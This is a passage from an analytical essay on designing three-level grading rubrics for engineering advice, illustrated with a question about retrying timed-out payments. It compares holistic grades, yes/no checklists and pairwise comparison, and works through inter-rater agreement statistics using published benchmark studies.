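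This answer recommends the colleague's plan unchanged, so it gets level 0 under the note about counting only ideas that change what the colleague should do. Maloo has a similar principle, "Test action, not acknowledgment". A rule that gave level 2 for "discussing saturation, retry limits and double charges" would have given this answer level 2. When Šindelář and colleagues had a language model write no-credit answers, one of the faults they asked for was trying to "talk around" the question, as this answer does. It would have reached level 1 if it had told the colleague to send the same payment ID with each attempt so that customers don't pay twice.

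The terse answer from earlier causes the opposite problem: "No. One retry at most, and find out what's saturated." It would probably fail under Maloo's rules for criteria, which require an answer to explain the mechanism behind an observation. That requirement makes sense for KWBench, where the recommended instruction to models includes "Be thorough and specific". But the retry rubric grades the decision. The word "saturated" gives the cause and "one retry at most" limits the retries, so the answer gets level 2 under the note that one word can be enough. "No, that will make it worse" gets level 0 because it gives neither a cause nor a specific danger.

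The terse answer also leaves out the payment ID, so a colleague who took it literally might add a retry that charges some customers twice. The rubric allows this omission despite the risk, because the service may already use payment IDs and the question doesn't specify whether it does. A team that wanted to act on the answers without further review could require the ID at levels 1 and 2, or ask a follow-up question about how to make the retry safe.

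An answer can also have senior framing and a fatal error:

"I wouldn't add the retries as proposed. Timeouts at peak suggest the service is saturated, so three retries could bring it down. I would allow one retry, cap retries at 10% of normal traffic and look for the bottleneck. I would also give the retry a new payment ID so the service doesn't reject it as a duplicate."

Everything in the answer before its last sentence deserves level 2, but the new ID removes the protection against charging twice. If a fifth of the payments that time out have gone through, 1% of all payments at peak are at risk of a second charge. No rule about framing covers this, so the rubric needs a gate. This answer fails the gate because it adds a harmful step. The terse answer passes because the gate doesn't apply to harmful steps that an answer merely fails to prevent.

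If a grader makes one mistake on a gate, an answer can drop from level 2 to level 0, so a gate should cover only errors that nearly all engineers would recognise as serious once pointed out. Graders can also record that an answer failed the gate, so that the results distinguish a model that frames problems well but has one dangerous habit from a model that approves everything.

### Why level 1 is not "some of level 2"

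Level 1 needs its own careful definition. If it went to any answer that met part of the level 2 definition, two answers to the retry question would be ranked in the wrong order. The answer with the new payment ID would get at least level 1, because it has both parts of level 2, a cause and a limit on retries. The ordinary junior answer, with its growing delay and payment ID, has neither part and would get level 0, although it is much safer to follow.

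An answer can fall short of level 2 by being wrong or by being limited. Šindelář and colleagues encountered both faults when they generated answers for training automatic graders. Their instructions for partial-credit answers allowed a plausible misreading of the text or missing information. The instructions for no-credit answers allowed the same two faults, as well as evading the question. Since an answer with missing information could belong to either level, the rubric for each question had to separate the levels.

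Level 1 needs its own description of what a competent engineer would get right without the senior insight. Correctness should be judged by the situation the engineer has in mind. The junior engineer is thinking of brief faults, and the answer earns level 1 because its safeguards are sound for those, even though it overlooks load as a possible cause of the timeouts. An explanation for graders could follow the pattern of Wilson's chemistry comment: "Protects customers from double charges and reduces the strain of brief overload, but stops short of considering whether load is causing the timeouts."

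This also makes the grade more useful, because someone who sees level 1 knows that the advice improves on the colleague's plan but may not suit the cause. They would learn much less from a grade that could also mean "brilliant analysis with a dangerous last step".

### "Thorough", "deep" and the length of a criterion

Words such as "thorough" and "deep" don't specify how much is enough, so two graders can agree on everything an answer contains and still disagree about whether it is thorough. These words also lead graders to favour longer answers. Of the three hard answers, the one that lists every concept looks the most thorough and the terse one looks the least, but their grades are in the reverse order.

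Such wording is still common. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instructed model graders to give the middle of three grades when elements were "incomplete, lacking depth, or missing important aspects". The wording does less harm there because it applies to one narrow criterion at a time. If a grader used it on a whole answer to the retry question, it would again amount to "some of level 2".

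If a level is described as "shows deep understanding of reliability", the grader has to judge how deep the understanding is. Rewriting the description as "gives load as a possible cause and limits the retries for that reason" gives the grader two things to look for instead. Maloo gives a similar example from a task about announcing layoffs. The weak criterion was whether the response identified the remaining employees as the audience. The stronger version also requires the response to explain that they are the audience because the company's future depends on them and they might leave.

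Sharma and colleagues found in two experiments on wording that more detail doesn't always help. Their benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 human-written criteria for grading long reports by AI research tools. In one experiment, a model graded the reports using criteria with and without short examples in brackets. They measured its agreement with human experts using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each grade equal weight, however rare it is. Including the examples raised macro F1 by 0.012 to 0.036, depending on which tool had written the reports and whether the model had two or three grades to choose from.

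In the other experiment, a language model expanded each criterion into one sentence of about 100 words, with extra details, definitions and examples. Agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. For reports by Google's tool, graded on a two-grade scale, it fell from 0.76 to 0.56.

This doesn't prove that long criteria are bad in themselves. The model that expanded the criteria had instructions to keep the original meaning but also to add any information that might be missing, so some expanded criteria probably included requirements that the human experts had never set. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that the meaning drifted. An expanded level 2 rule for the retry question might mention connection pools, latency charts, exponential backoff and circuit breakers. A grader could then fail the terse answer for leaving them out and favor the answer that lists concepts.

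The results support giving only a few short examples, as the retry rubric does with "saturated", "overloaded" and "out of connections". But graders need to know that such lists are incomplete. Sharma and colleagues told their model graders that the examples were correct but not exhaustive. Without that instruction, a grader might reject "the card network is throttling us", even though it also gives load as the cause.

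### Trying out the rubric

The last step is to grade fresh answers and look for grades that seem wrong. Applying the rubric to an earlier answer reveals one problem. That answer attributed the timeouts to a shortage of database connections and proposed a 30-second timeout in place of retries. It gets level 2 under the rules above because it gives load as the cause and rejects the retries, even though its fix fails under lasting overload.

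The note about delays should be broadened to read: "A plan that only makes requests wait longer, through a delay between retries or a longer timeout, is not enough for level 2." The answer then drops to level 0, because it doesn't identify any danger of retrying either. Some engineers may think spotting the shortage deserves level 1. That disagreement is worth settling during the trial, and the answer should become an anchor, since other people and models are likely to suggest the same fix.

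Reviewers who didn't write the rubric are more likely to notice such problems. Sharma and colleagues had one person draft each question and its criteria, another review them until both were satisfied, and a third check them independently. Trials can also show that the map itself needs work. Wilson and Carstensen found that the arithmetic questions meant to require abstract modelling in a German mathematics test were somewhat easier than expected, and recommended a follow-up investigation. If nearly every junior engineer in a trial gave load as the cause of the timeouts, the retry question would have the same problem, and no change of wording would fix it.

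After each revision, someone should regrade the earlier answers, because a rule that corrects one grade can make another wrong. For instance, the broader note about waiting might lead a grader to mark down the proposal to queue failed payments until traffic drops. Those payments wait longer, but the plan also moves work away from the peak, so it should stay at level 2. Adding it as an anchor answer next to the 30-second timeout would show graders the difference.

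## One three-level judgement, several yes/no checks, or a comparison

The retry rubric produces a single grade. A grader could instead work through a list of yes/no checks, or compare two answers and pick the better one. Evaluations of language models use all three formats, and published comparisons of the formats seem to contradict one another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies held constant.

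### The retry question in each format

A checklist for the retry question needs only four items, all of which come from the rubric. Does the answer:

1. give load as a likely or possible cause of the timeouts?
2. reject, postpone or limit the retries for that reason?
3. identify something that can go wrong when the caller retries a payment, and give a step that reduces the danger?
4. avoid any added step that could charge customers twice, and avoid recommending retries without limit?

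The table shows how five of the earlier answers do in each format. Each checklist item is worth one point. In the last column, a grader compares each answer with the typical level 1 answer, which has a growing delay and a payment ID.

| Answer | Three-level grade | Checklist points | Compared with the typical level 1 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical level 0 answer | 0 | 1 | Worse |
| Typical level 1 answer | 1 | 2 | – |
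| Typical level 2 answer | 2 | 4 | Better |
| "No. One retry at most, and find out what's saturated." | 2 | 3 | Graders may disagree: it suits the cause better but leaves out the payment ID |
| Senior framing, but a new payment ID for the retry | 0 | 3 | Worse, if the grader notices the new ID |

Adding up the points gives the answer that could charge customers twice a higher score than the ordinary junior answer and the same score as the terse one. The addition causes this problem, because the same four checks reproduce the rubric's grades if a fixed rule combines them. The rule gives level 2 to an answer that passes items 1, 2 and 4, level 1 to any other answer that passes items 3 and 4, and level 0 to the rest.

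A three-level grade can therefore be a short checklist with a rule that turns the checks into a grade, and the remaining difference is who applies the rule. A holistic grader applies it mentally and can allow for a good answer that the rubric writer didn't foresee. With separate checks and a fixed rule, anyone can see which check an answer failed, but one wrong "yes" can change the grade.

A comparison is quick because it needs no rule. But a grader comparing "Yes. Timeouts are usually temporary" with "Yes, but follow best practice and monitor it closely" will pick one, even though both are level 0.

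### What happens when two grades replace three

Sharma and colleagues also used the data from their wording experiments to test whether a middle grade is worth having. Three commercial research tools each wrote a report on every question, 303 reports in all. Nine experts and three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded the reports on each criterion as "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". Agreement between the models and the experts, measured by macro F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with these three grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. They concluded that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

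The evidence for the ambiguity half of that claim is weaker than it looks, because Sharma and colleagues produced the two-grade results by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" rather than by running a separate round of grading. Merging can't lower raw agreement, because two graders who gave the same grade before still do, and two who were split between "partially" and "not" now agree.

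Random guessing also scores higher with two grades than with three. If a grader guesses at random but uses each grade as often as the humans do, its F1 for a grade equals the share of criteria with that grade. Its macro F1 is the average of these shares, which is 1/3 with three grades and 1/2 with two. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the models average about 0.32 with three grades and 0.46 with two. This rescaling shrinks the gap from 0.19 to 0.14 but doesn't remove it, so the middle grade probably was harder to agree on.

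The "partially satisfied" grade was also fairly rare. A criterion with this grade earned half its points. Changing these half points to zeros lowered the tools' overall scores by 0.06 to 0.08, so partially satisfied criteria carried roughly 12% to 16% of the available points, net of penalties. The grade still counted for a third of the three-grade macro F1.

Merging can even hide a problem. Suppose two graders, A and B, each grade the same 90 answers to the retry question:

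| | B: level 0 | B: level 1 | B: level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: level 0** | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| **A: level 1** | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| **A: level 2** | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The two graders agree on 66 answers (73%). Merging level 1 into level 0 raises this to 70 (78%) and macro F1 from 0.73 to 0.75. But kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), falls from 0.60 to 0.50, because chance agreement rises from 33% to 56%. If level 1 is merged into level 2 instead, the graders agree on 86 answers and kappa is 0.90. They can therefore tell whether an answer is adequate but often disagree about whether it is senior, and merging level 1 into level 0, as Sharma and colleagues did, would keep only the distinction they often disagree about.

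The other half of the claim, about discriminative power, has some support. The three tools ranked in the same order with three grades as with two. Google's scored 0.677 with three and 0.615 with two, OpenAI's 0.664 and 0.597, and Perplexity's 0.566 and 0.487. But three tools can be ranked in only six ways, and Perplexity's was so far behind that almost any scoring would have put it last. Each report's score also combined about 26 criteria, so losing a few half points made little difference. A rubric that gives each answer a single grade has no other criteria to offset that loss. If one model gives level 1 answers to ten questions and another gives level 0 answers to all ten, merging the two levels makes the models look equally bad.

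Merging upwards can distort results too. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of model graders on records of AI agents using software tools, a grader could give 0, 0.5 or 1. When 0.5 counted as correct, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, which each gave 0.5 more than a quarter of the time, gained 12 and 13 points and took the top two places. The new ranking of graders barely correlated with the old one (0.03). This shows how much a ranking can depend on how the middle grade is counted, but it isn't evidence for partial credit, because a 0.5 there meant that the grader was unsure, not that the work was half good.

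Yes/no checks don't remove ambiguity either. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, pairs of experts marked whether answers to 101 tasks met each criterion. They agreed with a kappa of 0.59 and a macro F1 of 0.81. Graders could disagree, for example, about whether "the service is busy at peak" satisfies the yes/no item "Gives load as a possible cause".

### One rubric or many separate criteria

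*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of getting a language model to score open answers. The simplest puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for one score. In the second, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. In the third, the grader checks each item on a list separately, yes or no, and the total is the score. The fourth uses separately weighted subcriteria that a model derived from the rubric, and the fifth uses software that tunes the prompt automatically.

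Dev and colleagues tried these methods with five models and measured the average difference between the scores and those of human experts, as a percentage of the scale. The table gives this error for two of the models, with the single rubric first in each pair.

| Task | Alternative to the single rubric | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Weighted subcriteria | 13.4% / 13.6% | 13.6% / 18.0% |
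| Replies to harmful requests | Weighted subcriteria | 9.8% / 23.5% | 13.3% / 38.7% |
| Biology questions | Yes/no list | 12.0% / 14.4% | 26.3% / 15.5% |
| DNA orders placed by AI agents | Yes/no list | 3.8% / 8.6% | 6.0% / 8.1% |

The single rubric did better than the weighted subcriteria with all five models on both tasks, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on essays. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. That seems right for anyone thinking of having a model split up a rubric, and it is consistent with the damage Sharma and colleagues saw when a model expanded their criteria.

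It is weaker evidence against a checklist that engineers write themselves, because a model wrote the RAND subcriteria and software set their weights using 85 model-written answers. The comparison on essays also gave the single rubric an advantage. The experts had given each essay one overall score from 1 to 6, so a model that gave one overall score was attempting the same judgement as the experts.

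The yes/no lists come closer to an engineer's checklist, but their results were mixed. On the biology questions, where the experts' own scoring guides had between 1 and 22 items per question, the list had a smaller error than the single rubric for three of the five models. On the DNA orders, the single rubric had the smaller error for all five. Dev and colleagues caution that the list's advantage on the biology questions may be due to chance, as there were only 48 answers. They suggest that the smaller models had trouble with many criteria in one prompt. Newer models are much stronger than any of these five, so they can probably handle the retry question's four checks in a single prompt.

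### How many levels graders can use

If three levels are better than two, five or ten might be better still. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

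The graders could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study compared numerical ranges rather than different numbers of categories, and this result doesn't show that six levels are best. The best range also depended on the material. On the 25 items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions and the source most like engineering advice, the 0 to 10 scale did best, with an ICC of 0.570 against 0.517 for 0 to 5.

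Older research in psychology and medicine did vary the number of categories. *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, 1985) simulated pairs of raters using scales of 2 to 100 points. Reliability rose most between two points and three, and very little beyond seven. With 60% exact agreement, for example, reliability was 0.54 on a seven-point scale and 0.59 on a 100-point scale.

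However, Cicchetti and colleagues kept the rate of exact agreement the same for every scale length, which favours long scales. Agreement on 60% of cases is only slightly better than chance with two equally common categories, where chance gives 50%, but much better with three, where chance gives 33%. Real raters usually reach exact agreement less often on longer scales. The two-grade results of Sharma and colleagues have the opposite bias, because merging grades could only increase exact agreement. Neither study shows whether a third level is worth having.

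*Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) reports a study in which 149 people, mostly students, rated the service at a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a scale from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.88 with two points, 0.86 with three and 0.89 with four, and peaked at 0.94 with eight or nine. The three-point scale was also the weakest at separating the people with the highest overall opinion of the place from those with the lowest, though its differences from the two-point scale were not statistically significant.

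This is the least favourable evidence for three levels, but the scales were very different from a rubric. Preston and Colman labelled only the two ends, "very poor" and "very good", so each person had to decide what a 2 out of 3 meant. By contrast, level 1 in the retry rubric has a description and three anchor answers. A seven-level version would need six boundaries as clear as the one between "back off between attempts" and "hold off until we've checked", and it is hard to think of six such differences in answers to one question.

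Finer scores can help in training models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models on medical and scientific questions. A grader model scored the small models' answers on each criterion, using either true/false or a scale from 0 to 10. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight get the same total. Scores from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties, and the resulting models did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger of two graders.

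The finer scores were not consistently more accurate, though. With the stronger grader, they matched the reference verdicts less often than true/false grades did in all four settings. Three larger models, not people, produced those reference verdicts by vote. A long scale can therefore help to rank answers without improving decisions about whether an answer meets a requirement, and three-level grading depends on those decisions.

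### Choosing the better of two answers

In comparative judgement, graders see two answers at a time and choose the better one, so there is no scale to choose. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a ranking. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone.

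The usual statistical model today is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer i a quality value θᵢ and assumes that the probability of a grader preferring answer i to answer j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

A computer finds the values that make the graders' actual choices most likely. Thurstone's version is similar but uses the normal distribution. Suppose graders prefer the level 2 retry answer to the level 1 answer 80% of the time, and the level 1 answer to the level 0 answer 90% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the gaps in quality are ln 4 ≈ 1.4 and ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Multiplying the odds gives 36 to 1, so the model predicts that graders would prefer the level 2 answer to the level 0 answer about 97% of the time.

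The formula uses only the differences between quality values. Adding 10 to every value changes none of the probabilities, so no particular value means "senior" or even "adequate". If five models all approved the colleague's three retries, one of them would still rank first in the comparisons.

Comparison can work very well for ordering answers. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write three responses to each of 30 realistic legal tasks, using different instructions to produce three quality levels. Practising attorneys then scored the responses with rubrics and also compared them in pairs. For each task, the researchers measured how well each method's results matched the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubric scores averaged 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

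The individual comparisons were not that accurate, favouring the response intended to be better 67% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores and 50% for guessing. The good ranking came from pooling about 50 comparisons per task. An evaluator who can make only one or two judgements per answer shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.9.

The result is a serious reason to doubt checklists, but a weaker reason to doubt rubrics with described levels. The legal rubrics added points for structure, style and substance and subtracted them for errors. Their writers finished them before the three versions existed, so the rubrics didn't specify how many points the differences between the versions were worth. The retry rubric starts from the differences between neighbouring levels. It might still rank answers less accurately than comparison, and a trial with the same graders using both methods would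 measure any gap.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models' work with professionals' work, which is closer to a fixed standard. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, built tasks from their own work and supplied a finished piece of work for each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from models and humans. Each comparison took more than an hour, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested at the time, to be as good as or better than the human's.

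"As good as a professional's work about half the time" is more informative than a model's rank. But the figure depends on the work the professional handed in. If that professional were the senior engineer who approved three retries on the way to a meeting, the level 1 answer would beat "senior" work. The figure also doesn't show what the losing answers lacked. To find out, Patwardhan and colleagues had to analyse the written reasons of the experts, who most often faulted models for not fully following instructions.

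A model can make the comparisons more cheaply, though less accurately. The automated grader built for GDPval agreed with the experts 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, a small Gemini model matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 84%.

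Comparisons can produce levels if graders compare each new answer with anchor answers that mark the boundaries between levels. For the retry question, an answer at least as good as "Is it overloaded at peak? If so, retries will make it worse, so let's hold off until we've checked" would get level 2. A worse answer that is still at least as good as "Fine, but use the same payment ID each time so nobody pays twice" would get level 1. Someone still has to choose the anchors and define "as good as". Otherwise a grader might prefer a long answer full of safeguards to the short anchor that holds off on retries, and the upper boundary would move.

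This dependence on unstated standards is one reason that Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, still favours rubrics for law exams. Nagl acknowledges that comparisons recovered the order of the legal responses better, but a rubric lets people check the standard, how the grader applied it and the final decision. An engineer who disputes a level 1 grade can likewise point to the sentence that gives load as the cause, but would have nothing specific to dispute after losing a comparison.

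### When three levels are worth their cost

A third level adds a second boundary, which someone has to define, illustrate with anchors and test. The extra work is worthwhile if level 1 answers call for a different action from both level 0 and level 2 answers. For example, a team might use a model's level 2 answers directly, send level 1 answers to a senior engineer for review and discard level 0 answers. If the team would reject everything below level 2, a yes/no check at the upper boundary leads to the same decisions with less work.

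Graders also have to agree well enough at both boundaries, so a trial should measure agreement at each one separately. The two graders of the 90 answers disagreed four times across the lower boundary and twenty times across the upper one, a difference that their overall agreement of 73% doesn't show. If better wording and anchors didn't improve agreement at the upper boundary, the evaluator should report only whether answers reached level 1, since the level 2 grades would be too unreliable to use.

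The answers also need to be spread across the levels. If 95 of 100 answers are level 2, the evaluator can't use the rubric to tell apart the models that wrote them, and needs harder questions or a comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues chose win rates partly because they have no upper limit. Once models routinely beat the human work, evaluators can compare them against a stronger model's work instead.

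An evaluator can also combine the formats. Graders who have read an answer closely enough to give it a level can record the four checks with little extra effort, and the checks show why the answer got its grade. Comparisons take more judgements, so it makes sense to save them for models whose answers have nearly the same mix of levels.

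## How far human graders agree

Two engineers who apply the same rubric to the same answers will grade some of them differently. This disagreement can look small or large depending on the statistic, so it helps to calculate all the common statistics from a single set of grades.

### Four statistics from one table

Suppose two engineers separately grade 100 answers to the retry question. These grades are invented:

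| | Second grader: level 0 | Second grader: level 1 | Second grader: level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: level 0 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| First grader: level 1 | 7 | 26 | 12 | 45 |
| First grader: level 2 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| Total | 28 | 44 | 28 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers that both engineers graded the same, here (20 + 26 + 14)/100, or 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If the two engineers' grades were unrelated, both would still give level 0 to 8% of the answers, level 1 to about 20% (0.45 × 0.44), and level 2 to 7%, so chance agreement is about 35%.

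The earlier formula for kappa, which corrects for this luck, gives

κ = (0.60 − 0.352) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.38.

The engineers therefore achieved 38% of the agreement beyond chance that was possible.

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, whether the grades are one level apart or two. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ.

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of answers to which the first grader gave level i and the second gave level j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. Linear weights set the penalty at the number of levels between the grades, so it is 1 or 2. Quadratic weights square that number, so it is 1 or 4. The engineers differ by one level on 37 answers and by two levels on 3, compared with 49.4 and 15.4 expected by chance. This gives

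- linear: 1 − (37 + 2 × 3) / (49.4 + 2 × 15.4) = 0.46
- quadratic: 1 − (37 + 4 × 3) / (49.4 + 4 × 15.4) = 0.56

Both weighted kappas are higher than plain kappa because the engineers rarely differ by two levels. Which weights to use depends on how much worse a two-level disagreement is than a one-level disagreement.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the levels as the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and splits the variance of the grades into parts:

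ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_graders + V_error).

V_answers comes from differences between answers, V_graders from some graders being stricter on average, and V_error from everything else, including disagreements about particular answers. For the table, the ICC is 0.31 / (0.31 + 0 + 0.25), or 0.56. With two graders and many answers, the ICC nearly always matches quadratically weighted kappa, but it also works with more graders and finer scales.

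Researchers often describe these figures with labels from Landis and Koch, who call 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". By these labels, the two engineers' agreement is fair without weights and moderate with them. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, uses the labels but acknowledges that they are arbitrary.

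### One figure for two boundaries

As with the two graders of 90 answers, these summary figures don't show where the engineers disagree, so an evaluator should also calculate kappa at each boundary between levels.

At the lower boundary, where levels 1 and 2 count as the same grade, the engineers agree on 82 answers. Chance agreement is 59%, so kappa is 0.56. At the upper boundary, where levels 0 and 1 count as the same grade, they agree on 75 answers. Chance agreement is 61%, so kappa is only 0.36.

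Reporting only the quadratically weighted kappa of 0.56 would make the level 2 grades look more reliable than they are. The two engineers agreed on level 2 for only 14 of the 39 answers that either of them graded level 2. They agreed more often on level 0, for 20 of the 38 answers that either of them gave that grade.

Anyone reporting kappa should also report percent agreement and how often each grader used each level, because kappa depends on both. Suppose two other engineers also agreed on 82% of answers at the lower boundary, but each gave level 0 to only 10% of them. Chance agreement would also be 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa would be zero. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values from different studies can't be compared reliably.

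### Answers in the middle of the scale

Some of the best evidence on which answers are hard to grade comes from an exam problem about a stone thrown from a library roof. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four physics instructors grade handwritten solutions by first-year engineering students. The instructors had all taught the course, and they wrote the rubrics together. They practised on other solutions before each round, then graded ten independently.

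In round one, the instructors used a holistic rubric. They looked at the whole solution, then scored six skills from 0 (no attempt) to 3 (mastery). In round two, they used a checklist that awarded points for particular steps and results. The table gives the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for their total scores.

| | All ten answers | Very good or very bad answers | Middling answers |
|---|---|---|---|
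| Round one, holistic rubric | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Round two, checklist | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The instructors' ICC on middling answers was very low before they had a checklist, but it may overstate how much they disagreed. Round one had only three middling answers, and an ICC falls when the answers are close in quality, even if the graders are just as consistent.

In the published scores from round one, the three middling answers averaged between 11.5 and 14.25 out of 18, while the other seven averaged between 4.75 and 18. The instructors disagreed more about the middling answers, where the variance from instructors was about 4.3, compared with 2.8 for the others. The variance between the answers differed far more, at 1.7 for the middling ones and 34.5 for the rest. If the middling answers had varied as much as the other seven, the same disagreements would have given an ICC of 34.5 /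 (34.5 + 4.3), or 0.89.

The low figure still matters to anyone who needs to tell middling answers apart, as a grader at the upper boundary often does. But it isn't evidence that the instructors became much less consistent in the middle of the scale.

The improvement in round two is also hard to attribute to the checklist, because the instructors graded different solutions from those in round one. Three of the ten solutions in round two got 20 points from all four instructors, while only one solution in round one got the same score from everyone. The two most disputed solutions in round two had standard deviations of 2.4 and 2.7 points, about as large as the worst in round one. The scores for individual skills provide some evidence that the checklist helped. In round one, the ICC was 0.93 for recognising constant acceleration but only 0.44 for identifying the right principles and 0.41 for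 carrying out the mathematics. In round two, the lowest ICC for any skill was 0.60. But the checklist grouped the skills differently, so these comparisons are approximate.

Larger samples in medicine show a similar pattern. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but 48% for atypia, a borderline condition.

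### Agreement among people who know the subject

People grading computer programs can disagree badly even when they use a rubric. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) divided 28 people into groups of four and had everyone in a group grade the same 40 Java programs by beginners. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with any number of graders. Alpha averaged 0.2 for correctness and under 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. A common rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667.

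Messer and colleagues also hid a repeated program in the second half of the work. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. The test is strict, since changing any one grade counts as a failure, but it shows that part of the disagreement between two graders may come from each grader's own inconsistency.

A study by Hicks and Diefes-Dux, which Messer and colleagues describe, used a format a bit closer to the three-level scale. Undergraduate teaching assistants in an engineering course graded programming homework on criteria with four levels, from "no evidence" to "fully achieved". They agreed with the course leader 49.4% of the time.

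Experienced professionals seem to agree more, at least on narrow yes/no criteria. The law and finance experts in *PRBench* reached a kappa of 0.59. Its instructions required criteria that most readers would apply in the same way, and when independent experts reviewed the finished rubrics, agreement that the criteria were valid reached 93.9%. That percentage isn't on the same scale as kappa, but if about half the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.59 would correspond to roughly 80% agreement. Experts therefore seem to find it easier to accept a criterion than to agree on whether an answer meets it.

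Doctors' verdicts on medical advice show how a high percentage can hide a modest kappa. HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, includes 60,896 yes/no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's reply met a criterion. In the 29,511 cases that more than one physician judged, Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 22.5%. However, 77% of all verdicts were "met", so two physicians whose verdicts were unrelated would still agree about 65% of the time. That puts kappa a little under 0.4, about the same as for the two engineers who agreed on only 60% of their answers. (The HealthBench paper gives agreement between physicians as 55% to 75%. This is probably lower than 77.5% because it uses macro F1, which gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.)

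Missing information seems to be one cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the patient's question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. The retry question deliberately leaves out the cause of the timeouts, so it could cause similar disagreement unless graders know how to treat an answer that guesses the cause, one that asks about it and one that covers both possibilities. But missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would leave most of it in place.

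### Would the maintainer accept it?

Professionals can also disagree about whether good work is acceptable. In a 2026 experiment, four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models. Most of the changes had passed automated tests, but the maintainers said they would reject many of them, often for poor code quality.

To estimate how much of this was noise in the maintainers' own decisions, the experimenters mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know who had written what. They accepted only 68% of these human changes, although on average they rated them 90% of the way to acceptable. This resembles a dispute at the upper boundary, where reviewers agree that the work is competent but disagree about whether it deserves the top grade.

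The experimenters then divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have been accepted.

Comparing AI work with human work under the same reviewers is sensible, but the division corrects only for good changes that maintainers reject, not for bad changes they accept. If they also accept 10% of bad changes, and q is the share of good changes, then 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.34, which makes q about 41% instead of 50%.

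The 32% of human changes that the maintainers rejected may not all be noise, because projects' standards change over the years and the reviewers lacked some of the automated checks they normally use. The 68% acceptance rate also doesn't show how often two maintainers agree, because each change had only one reviewer. For a three-level rubric, it would be better to have at least two engineers grade a sample of the answers, and to include some answers by human engineers without telling the graders which ones they are.

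### One answer scored 1, 7 and 8

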